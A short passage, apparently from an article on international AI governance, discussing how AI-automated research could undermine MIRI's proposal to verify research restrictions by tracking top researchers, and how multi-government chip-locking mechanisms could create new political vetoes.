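More capable AI could also make verification harder. MIRI's plan for restricting research relies on only a small number of people being able to do it. The post includes a guess that progress in AI methods would fall to about a third of its current speed if the top 500 researchers stopped. Interviews with those people would reveal much less if AI systems did most of the work. The employees who signed the July letter were worried about this kind of automated research. A country with few experts could then become a required party because of the chips and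 models it already had.

Some technical tools would create new vetoes. Scher and colleagues mention chips that lock unless several governments keep approving them. A country that left the agreement would soon lose the use of its chips, which would make leaving much less attractive. But any of those governments could also withhold its approval in an unrelated dispute and demand a concession before letting another country's data centres keep running.
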